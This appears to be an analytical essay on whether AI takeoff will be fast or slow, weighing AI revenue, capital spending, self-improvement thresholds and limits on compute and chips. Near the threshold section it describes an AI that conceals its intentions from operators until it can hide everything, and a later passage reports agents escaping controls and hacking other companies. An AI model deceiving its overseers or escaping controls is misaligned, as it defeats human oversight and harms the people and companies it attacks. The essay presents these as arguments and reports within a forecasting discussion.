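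Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue depends on unimportant details of accounting. If Google answers a search with its own model, no sale takes place, but if it bought the same service from another company, the purchase would add to AI revenue. Reported figures can also be wrong. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion instead of about $70 billion. The $20 billion hardly matters on a logarithmic scale, since adding it back only raises the factor from 3.2 to 3.3.

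Whether we measure cost or capital expenditure matters much more, because capital expenditure counts equipment in full when companies buy it. From 2023 through 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will have spent roughly $930 billion more than they would have at their 2022 rate. Spreading that over six years, as Alphabet does in its accounts, gives about $155 billion a year before electricity and staff.

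The upper end of the range is also open to dispute. Christiano accepted that AI's impact would have to reach about $100 trillion a year to strictly rule out a fast takeoff, though he thought $10 trillion would already make one much less plausible.

| Measure of AI's impact | Annual amount | Factor if the range ends at $10 trillion | Factor if it ends at $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 |
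| Equipment cost at the four largest spenders | $155 billion | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Generative AI revenue | $200 billion | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| AI industry's capex | $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |

Starting from even odds, these factors would raise the probability of slow takeoff to between 71% and 86%. That is a significant increase, but it still leaves a 14% to 29% chance of fast takeoff. Every figure in the table depends on spreading the fast view's probability evenly.

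### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about today's AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected in the same discussion that Christiano had invented a prediction for him. Byrnes thinks human-level AI will be a different kind of system from today's language models, so his view of takeoff doesn't predict how much language models will earn. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be absurd to conclude that the law gives equal probability to every scale of half-life from a tiny fraction of a second to the lifetime of the universe. To forecast AI revenue, he would look at what the systems can do and how large their markets are.

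Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff speed implies limits on what weaker AI can do. If language models transform the world before human-level AI exists, that is a slow takeoff, even if human-level AI later turns out to work quite differently. Someone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect that language models won't transform the world before then.

Byrnes accepted much of this. He didn't expect AI to matter as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution unless it differed in important ways from today's language models. But he asked why language models couldn't level off at about the importance of the internet, the automobile or the printing press. That impact would be enormous by ordinary standards and still consistent with his view of takeoff.

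Christiano then asked where Byrnes thought the plateau would be. If it could be almost anywhere, Christiano argued, Byrnes should become somewhat less confident with each level that AI passes. If Byrnes thought it was almost certainly between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, Christiano wanted to know what made the first amount possible and the second impossible.

The answer can change the result more than the choice between revenue and cost. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff had always given a 90% chance that AI revenue would pass $1 trillion a year before takeoff. Reaching that level would then favor slow takeoff by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, compared with 6 in the table. Only revenue well above $1 trillion would change this person's view much.

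Byrnes also thought the bottom of Christiano's range was far too low. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that nobody reasonable would have predicted that AI revenue would stay below $1 billion forever, so passing that level should be only weak evidence. If the range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, the factor for OpenAI and Anthropic's present revenue falls from 3.2 to 2.1.

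Christiano didn't think the abilities behind the revenue were so predictable, because it wasn't obvious beforehand that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. He thought people who believe in a deep divide between such systems and real intelligence could explain away each success afterward, possibly until the end. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by these abilities should change their mind somewhat. But he didn't think $1 billion of revenue added much, since the information technology industry was earning over $1 trillion. This reply is weaker now that two AI companies earn more than a tenth of that amount.

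Byrnes is right that a fast takeoff doesn't imply an even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion, though it does imply some upper limit, as Christiano argues. Present revenue is therefore evidence for slow takeoff, but its strength depends heavily on where someone expected that limit to be, and few people wrote down a number in advance.

Christiano drew a second conclusion from the same growth in revenue and investment. He thought such growth was almost certain if scaling up deep learning, the method behind language models, would soon transform the world, and about 25% likely otherwise, so seeing it should multiply the odds of such a transformation by about four. His probability rose from 25% to 50%, slightly less than the 57% that a factor of four would give. This is evidence that the current approach to AI will matter a great deal, which is a different claim from slow takeoff, because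 deep learning could transform the world quickly or slowly.

### Present value and bets on human-level AI

When customers pay for a coding assistant, they show that AI below human level is already useful. Buying chips in the hope of running human-level AI on them shows only that the investor thinks such AI may be built. An investor who expects a fast takeoff, with one company winning nearly everything, could have just as much reason to buy those chips.

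Suppose a company is considering buying $1 trillion of chips that will last six years. If weaker AI earns $200 billion a year on them, the company gets back $1.2 trillion. If weaker AI earns nothing, but there is a 4% chance of human-level AI worth $30 trillion to the company, the expected return is also $1.2 trillion. The company spends the same amount in both cases, but weaker AI is valuable only in the first. Speculative purchases like the second still use up a spending overhang, so they can slow takeoff without being good evidence that weaker AI will transform the economy.

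David Cahn, a venture capital investor, argues in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that much of the new investment is a bet on human-level AI. Companies were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers, and Cahn thought only human-level AI could justify the investments they were proposing for the next decade. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to be focused on selling existing AI to more customers. He could explain the scale of spending by Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave only as a pursuit of human-level AI.

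Cahn imagined two estimates of the chance of human-level AI, one implied by spending on data centers and the other by scientists' reasoning. He thought they were moving apart, because prominent researchers had become more cautious while companies were spending more. If so, the spending is mainly evidence of investors' optimism.

Later events have weakened part of this argument. When Cahn wrote it, ChatGPT was earning about $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn almost eight times that total. Cahn also thought that progress in new models had tapered off, but You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed an important threshold of usefulness late in 2025, which would help explain why revenue growth then sped up.

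Investment on this scale could also pay off without human-level AI. AI that raised world output by 1% would create more than $1 trillion of value a year, though AI companies would collect only part of it.

A rough comparison suggests that present demand can support much of the equipment companies have already bought, but not what they plan to buy. Generative AI revenue is nearly $200 billion a year, similar to the $155 billion annual cost of the four largest companies' AI equipment. But if the industry spent $1 trillion every year for six years, its annual equipment cost would rise to $1 trillion, five times present revenue. Investors who keep buying at this rate are therefore expecting revenue to grow. They need not expect human-level AI, because revenue that tripled every year would grow fivefold in about a year and a half.

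The mix of present value and speculation varies between companies. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Spread evenly, that is about $107 billion a year, so its revenue would have to grow by about a third to cover these commitments alone. OpenAI depends more on investors' expectations. According to Landymore, it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, more than 25% of its annualized revenue. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

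Christiano prefers to measure cost, which is less sensitive to how companies record their sales but includes spending on AI that doesn't exist yet. The factor of 6 for capital expenditure is therefore the least reliable in the earlier table. The factors based on revenue are better evidence about weaker AI, though they may be too low because many potential customers haven't yet adopted existing models.

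### How smoothly revenue has grown

The pattern of growth matters as well as the amount, because Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly steadily. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky considered a bet on Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano could win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential curve and lose if it was jumpier, but they didn't agree on how to measure this. Christiano tentatively guessed that income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. That implies at most about $320 million after five years, a tiny fraction of what AI coding products now earn.

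Revenue has also grown in bursts. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to an estimate by You and Bye. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023, then threefold in 2024. Anthropic's revenue had a similar burst of growth in early 2026. These bursts fit Yudkowsky's view that a modest improvement can suddenly make a system much more useful.

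The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic looks smoother, partly because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Generative AI revenue is still less than 0.2% of world output, so the bursts of growth, though large for individual companies, have been far too small to resemble a fast takeoff.

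If the companies' combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would pass $10 trillion in about four years and $100 trillion in about six. This is similar to an extrapolation that You and Bye make and call very naive, but it shows that the disagreement between Christiano and Byrnes may be settled soon. Either growth slows sharply within a few years, or AI reaches the level at which both would call the takeoff slow.

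AI companies' revenue growth shows some early signs of slowing. OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow in October or November 2026, and was 20% below what the company had hoped for. Anthropic has warned investors that its own growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Two months at one company are too little to establish a plateau. A lasting plateau would be consistent with Byrnes's view that language models will level off before a different kind of AI takes over.

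### The output test

Christiano's own test for slow takeoff has not been met, because world output is still growing only about 3% a year. This isn't yet strong evidence against a slow takeoff, because on either view AI would have a large effect on total output only fairly late. In 2023 he turned to AI revenue because he wanted evidence that would arrive sooner.

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed a milder sign, a year in which world output grows 10%. Christiano thought this was very likely before the end. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused it by spreading through the economy, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast. But if growth in chip production raised computing capacity from 2.5% of world output to 10%, and that alone produced most of the growth, it would sound to him more like part of a fast takeoff. A very large investment boom could therefore produce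 the 10% growth without settling their disagreement.

The test is much harder to meet if human-level AI is close. Christiano told Byrnes that the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about present systems was to expect human-level AI very soon, before weaker AI had time to grow.

Suppose AI can replace a company's researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, and a one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If output grew about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. If the one-year doubling began in 2036 instead, growth of 19% a year from 2032 to 2035 would be enough.

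## How proponents of fast takeoff explain the spending

People who expect a fast takeoff don't have to deny that AI attracts nearly $1 trillion a year. They need a reason why takeoff could still be sudden after so much investment, and they have offered at least four:

- The decisive system will come from work that the money has missed.
- AI has a threshold, and developers can spend heavily just below it without anything dramatic happening.
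- Language models are the wrong kind of algorithm.
- Heavy spending and a sudden end go together.

Only the last of these explanations gives a reason to expect the spending. The others are consistent with it, so it matters whether their proponents stated them before the boom began in 2023.

### A prototype off to one side

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that many technologies begin as unprecedented prototypes within big fields, because the thing most worth investing in wasn't where everyone was competing. His examples were the Wright Flyer, compared with all spending on machines for travel, and the first atomic pile and bomb, compared with all military research. Similarly, he thought, a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research while the system that ends the world is a "weird prototype off to one side".

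The next day, Yudkowsky objected that the slow view assumes no valuable secrets remain, using the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could discover but few yet know. On Christiano's view, nobody should be able to spend $1 billion on the key path to human-level AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky argued that this requires many powerful companies to know which path it is and how profitable it will be, and to have started investing as early as they could. His fiction includes a world like that, where vaccine factories are ready before a pandemic starts, but he didn't think Earth resembled it.

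Christiano's argument requires less than this, because the path can be secret at first as long as people discover it before the end. In a separate online discussion, he argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it has pulled ahead, but in a large field people usually notice and invest heavily before then, as he thinks they did with solar power, digital computers, cars and deep learning.

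Yudkowsky's historical examples also support his argument less than they seem to. He needs a prototype that transforms the world almost immediately, and neither the Wright Flyer nor the first atomic pile did that. The Wright Flyer came from a small workshop, but airplanes took decades to change how most people travel. The atomic pile was part of the Manhattan Project, an enormous government program, so the approach was hardly neglected by 1942. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shulman adds that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

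The industry's size also makes it less likely that companies have neglected the right path. A thousandth of its annual capex is $1 billion, ten times the $100 million that, under this explanation, nobody has spent on that path. Companies could test many unusual ideas with a tiny fraction of their chips. They might still choose the wrong ideas, and the success of language models may draw researchers away from alternatives.

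Some ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the Transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a model for each input) as examples. An idea like this could be neglected for years because small experiments don't reveal its value. But showing its value would take a lot of computing power, so the group that did it would probably be one of the big spenders.

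Yudkowsky offered this explanation more than a year before ChatGPT, so he didn't invent it to excuse the boom. Even then it was a fallback, because a little over an hour earlier he had said that his model more or less ruled out trillions of dollars of investment. But he could imagine a substantial industry within ten years without human-level AI, including a much better Codex and AI companions earning $100 billion.

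The explanation would fail if the biggest spenders reached human-level AI with their main models and the methods they already use. Present trends point that way, since those models already do a growing share of AI research. In 2021 Yudkowsky allowed that the path to human-level AI might run through such heavily funded work, though he found this somewhat harder to imagine, and he expected disaster in that case too.

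### A threshold in self-improvement

Christiano argued in 2018 that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work so smoothly, and gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Two piles with factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical as pieces of engineering, but they behave very differently over time:

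| Generations | Neutrons per original neutron, factor 0.999 | Neutrons per original neutron, factor 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

Proponents of fast takeoff compare improvements to an AI to neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement enables slightly less than one more, the process dies out unless people keep adding their own. If each enables slightly more than one, it keeps growing without them. Investors could spend a trillion dollars on useful systems below this threshold, and nobody could tell from the spending or revenue how close the threshold was.

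Yudkowsky's main evidence for such jumps is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He thinks chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can also build nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that a small change to a brain still added a huge range of abilities, so such changes are possible and AI researchers could come across one.

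Shulman leans toward explaining human intelligence by the same things that matter for AI models, such as size and experience, though he says the evidence isn't conclusive. Primates can add neurons with a smaller increase in brain size than rodents can. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 13 times heavier, while in rodents it is about 40 times heavier. If Shulman is right, the human example is better evidence for the value of scaling than for a hidden threshold.

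Christiano's main objection to the threshold argument is that an earlier, slower system would take off first. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he says, an earlier one could have done it in a month. AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, and he sees no reason for this to happen only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds.

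The chain reaction supports this objection. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. If each generation lasts a thousandth of a second, doubling takes less than a second. But if each generation is a week of AI research, doubling takes 13 years, and human researchers would make most of the progress in the meantime. With a factor of 1.1, doubling would take about seven weeks. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to a sudden takeoff only if the factor rises quickly afterward or each round of improvement is very short.

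There should also be some warning below the threshold. With a factor of *k*, one improvement eventually leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself, which is 2 at a factor of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Anyone measuring AI's contribution to AI research would see it rise steeply as the factor approached the threshold, even if revenue and capital spending looked normal.

Yudkowsky also describes a threshold that such measurements would miss. An AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would probably catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason to wait, so its behavior would change suddenly even if its ability to deceive had improved gradually.

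The threshold argument is much older than the spending. Yudkowsky's 2021 comments refer to his 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He doesn't say where the threshold is, so the argument is compatible with almost any amount of spending. A long period in which AI clearly speeds up AI research without causing a runaway would be much better evidence against the argument than high spending.

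That period may have begun. The 1.7-fold speedup that the AI Futures Project calculated for Anthropic is good evidence for Christiano's claim that a mediocre self-improver would come first. But Yudkowsky complained that proponents of slow takeoff treat "before" as if it meant five years before, when it could mean five days. If modest speedups continue for two to three years, that would start to count against Yudkowsky. A jump to superintelligence within months would show that the intermediate stage existed but gave little warning.

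### A missing algorithm

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach human level, however much companies spend on them. In his 2023 discussion with Christiano, he described human-level AI as a system that can face something it doesn't know how to do and figure it out. He thought language models were very good at recombining concepts people had already written down. They could also invent new concepts and correct their own mistakes a little, he thought, but not reliably enough to keep doing so indefinitely without going wrong. He expected them to level off as mainly assistants to skilled people. A system that could keep inventing concepts and correcting its mistakes might become radically superhuman within a couple of years of researchers learning how to build it.

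In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, proves it. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain fits into a small genome. Nobody yet knows how the cortex's algorithm works. Byrnes guesses that AI based on a similar algorithm could reach human level on about one gaming chip, even when training from scratch, and would need less than a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022.

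If training compute grows fivefold a year, a thousandth of a 2022 training run is about 1/125,000 of a 2025 run. For a run the size of Grok 4's, that is 4 × 10²¹ operations, which would cost about $8,000 at the earlier example's price. Even if the new algorithm needed 3 × 10²³ operations, a rough estimate of what a human brain performs in a lifetime, training would cost only about $600,000.

If Byrnes is right, almost none of the present spending is needed to reach human-level AI. He expects getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of research and no more than two years. Developers would need little money, so they would have little reason to release an early version to earn revenue.

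Byrnes concedes that such valuable breakthroughs rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but he gives some examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. A proof made with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026. The example still shows that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but it now also strengthens the objection that existing AI will discover the next algorithm, which would make the discovery a product of the spending. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine. He added that he might not care much if they did find the algorithm, because the most dangerous period would come afterward.

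In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Cotra questioned the general idea of a missing insight. If evolution once found an innovation that let brains scale well, she suggested, the equivalent for AI might already have happened with the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. Byrnes answers that people can still do things that language models can't. For example, children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on no grammatical language wouldn't.

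Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, the first version might be very inefficient. If it needed a million times as much computation as the finished version, training it would cost about $8 billion. A large developer could afford that today, so it could get human-level results from the new method long before anyone could run it on a gaming chip. If efficiency then improved tenfold a year, the method would take six years to become as cheap as Byrnes expects, which would give competitors plenty of time to notice.

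Byrnes doubts that improvement would be so slow. He expects researchers to find the easy efficiency gains while the method still seems irrelevant, since nobody wants to wait a year for one training run. If they got stuck, they could borrow tricks from about 100,000 neuroscience papers. He argues that a gradual takeoff would require something to keep the method below superintelligence for years while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't think what that would be. This is a reasonable challenge, but most new technologies have had such obstacles, and their inventors often didn't foresee them.

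Byrnes says he has worried about the same basic scenario since 2019, so his theory is not a response to the boom. He repeated his view of the cortex on December 4, 2026, in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026). He predicts that language models will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, that would be strong evidence against his theory. It would also count against the theory if someone found a brain-like algorithm and then needed a decade of expensive work to make it useful.

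### Heavy spending with a sharp end

Shulman predicted both large early investment and a fast takeoff. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, he said that broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but that AI would probably produce "tons of economic value" before then. Earlier systems would be worse at general reasoning but could partly compensate with advantages such as far more experience than any person. He expected their economic impact to accelerate as AI became better at managing its own introduction and less dependent on human coworkers.

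*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, has a similar structure. A leading company's computing power grows rapidly, AI takes over its coding, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so the scenario was never a firm forecast for 2027.

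Byrnes agrees with this scenario about the speed of takeoff but not about the cause. He explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

**Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be very low once researchers have the right algorithm. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rises, but optimization power grows even faster because AI systems do the research.

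| | Byrnes's missing algorithm | Automated research in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed | 0–30 person-years | Millions of person-years, by Byrnes's reading |
| Who does most of it | A small group of people | AI systems |
| Time to superintelligence | 0–2 years | About 1 year after AI automates coding |
| Role of earlier spending | Very small | Pays for AI researchers and their experiments |

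To do two million person-years of research in one year, a company would need about 200,000 AI systems doing research ten times as fast as people, and running them would require enormous data centers. Early spending therefore makes the sudden jump at the end of this scenario possible, while under the early investment argument it makes such a jump less likely.

The main objection is that more researchers don't necessarily speed up progress. If 200,000 AI researchers share the same chips, each has little compute for experiments and may miss methods that work only at large scale. Forethought's podcast discusses this limit and possible data shortages, though Davidson, one of the speakers, doesn't think a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more skeptical that AI will improve itself this way at all.

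Shulman's forecast could describe a slow or a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, depending on how much AI has already contributed to the economy when the explosion begins.

Shulman deserves more credit than the other proponents for anticipating the investment boom, because in 2021 he predicted enormous growth in the use of AI chips. *AI 2027* deserves less because it appeared two years into the boom, and the pace of progress it predicted is a better test of it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%, which would put the takeoff between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

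Neither result tests Shulman's expectation that progress will accelerate sharply at the end. His view would be wrong if AI became able to do everything a leading company's researchers do and progress then stayed close to its earlier pace for several years.

### Recent statements

In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of the year since Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name. They begin with what AI systems did rather than what companies spent. They report that programming agents automated tasks that take people hours, and that by March Anthropic had "stumbled upon" a model that could hack as well as a national government. In their account, agents began escaping controls inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July.

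The unexpected hacking ability fits Yudkowsky's view that modest improvements can suddenly produce powerful new abilities. But these systems came from companies at the center of the investment boom, so they are poor examples of AI built with a neglected approach. They fit the possibility he found harder to imagine in 2021, that the dangerous system would come from the kind of AI everyone was already funding.

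Some of the disagreement about timing has narrowed. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, even though Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

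Christiano himself now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He could still believe that AI improves continuously, since continuous progress can be very fast. But if AI took over in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, even though massive investment came before it.

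## How much further AI spending can rise

Investors can add a burst of AI spending during takeoff only if there is headroom left. Headroom is how much further AI spending or a developer's compute can grow before it reaches a financial or physical limit. It depends on a developer's share of the world's AI compute, AI's share of chip production, and AI's share of world output.

| Share | Recent level | Largest possible increase |
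|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of running AI compute | 15–20% (end of 2025) | 5- to 7-fold |
| AI's share of the most sought-after chip production | Just under 60% (2026) | 1.7-fold |
| AI capex as a share of world output | Almost 1% | About 25-fold, if AI absorbed all the world's investment |

The increases compound. If a developer's share of AI chips doubles while AI's share of chip production also doubles, the developer gets four times as many new chips.

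### The leading developers' share

Companies other than the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) had at the end of 2025. Its central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then running. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The other chips are used for tasks such as running smaller companies' models and choosing what people see on Instagram.

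OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI asked how long this could last. If the two companies' compute keeps quadrupling every year while the world's keeps tripling, their share grows by a third each year:

**Share after *t* years = starting share × (4/3)^t**

A 20% share then doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five.

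| End of year | Combined share | Largest remaining increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 5-fold |
| 2026 | 27% | 3.8-fold |
| 2027 | 36% | 2.8-fold |
| 2028 | 47% | 2.1-fold |
| 2029 | 63% | 1.6-fold |
| 2030 | 84% | 1.2-fold |

The headroom would run out in 2031, or in the first half of 2029 if all five large developers grew this fast, starting from 38%.

Recent sales roughly support the assumption that the world's compute is tripling. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. If chip performance per dollar improved at its usual 1.49-fold a year, the capacity it sold roughly tripled, though price increases may account for some of the revenue. The company expects growth to slow to about 75% in its next financial year (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*),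 which would mean about 2.6 times as much new capacity. Developers who kept quadrupling their compute would then use up their headroom sooner.

Other companies have reserved much of the remaining compute under long contracts. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

### Why growth must then slow

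Once OpenAI and Anthropic use nearly all AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For that total to quadruple every year, the computing capacity that chipmakers sell must also quadruple every year. Better chips provide a 1.49-fold increase each year, so spending must grow about 2.7-fold a year to make up the rest. The table starts from $1 trillion of capital spending in 2027, as Epoch AI does, and compares 2.7-fold annual growth with the recent trend of 70% a year.

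| Year | Capex growing 70% a year | Capex growing 2.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 2031 | $8.4 trillion | $52 trillion |

The 2031 figure in the last column is more than the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. Even on the slower path, AI spending would reach several percent of world output by then.

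Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. AI spending can outgrow the economy only while its share of the economy is rising. Once that share levels off, keeping up 70% growth in spending would require the whole economy to grow 70% a year.

Progress would continue even if spending leveled off. When the stock of chips has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If companies then spent the same amount each year on better chips, and retired none, the stock would still double in the first year and grow about 1.7-fold in the second. Growth would gradually slow toward 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which the chips improve. Developers could also keep training new models on the chips they already had.

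### Larger projects take longer

Growth might slow before the money runs out, because larger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long developers must wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer must do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
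| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. Epoch AI argues that this slows growth because investors prefer to scale up in stages. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors would rather pay for one expansion, see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide whether to pay for the next. When each expansion takes longer, they wait longer for the results that would justify the next one.

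OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times delays this to about 2035. The adjustment adds about a year to the wait for each tenfold increase. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of that on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about four months. If the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year, the next takes 16 months, the one after that 20 months, and so on. Reaching $1 trillion takes a little over five of these increases, or about nine years.

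So far, OpenAI has not slowed down in this way. It planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which is faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from. A long wait delays the arrival of chips, but it slows growth only if investors hold back the next order until they see the results of the last one. Many haven't held back, and Nvidia's supply agreements already run through the end of the decade.

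Companies can also shorten the wait. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, although such a project typically takes one to two years. Epoch AI acknowledges this example and that governments or AI itself could speed up construction. It still expects a slowdown but thinks the effect could be half as large. If each step added two months instead of four, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in about seven years.

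### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs logic circuits to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory to feed them data, and advanced packaging to join the two, all of which are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Most of that logic went into phones and computers, so there seemed to be plenty of room for AI chips to take a larger share.

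By March 2026, the main shortage had moved to logic chips. Chiam, Xie and Wang explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that all the main AI chips were switching to one family of production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. They expected AI to use just under 60% of that family's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 12%, which also covers older production lines. But the newer lines matter most for the next generation of AI chips, and AI's share of their output could rise only 1.2-fold from 86%.

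TSMC can't quickly add more production lines, because it must first build the cleanrooms to hold them. Chiam and his coauthors expected demand to exceed TSMC's capacity for two years. Meanwhile, TSMC can make more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. If it switched a quarter of these lines' 2026 phone chip production to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

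Memory is also hard to divert. If consumer device shipments fell by a quarter, the freed factory capacity would supply only about 20 to 27% more high-bandwidth memory. The drop would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured by the amount of data it holds, but high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much factory capacity for the same amount of data. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's main computer memory in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

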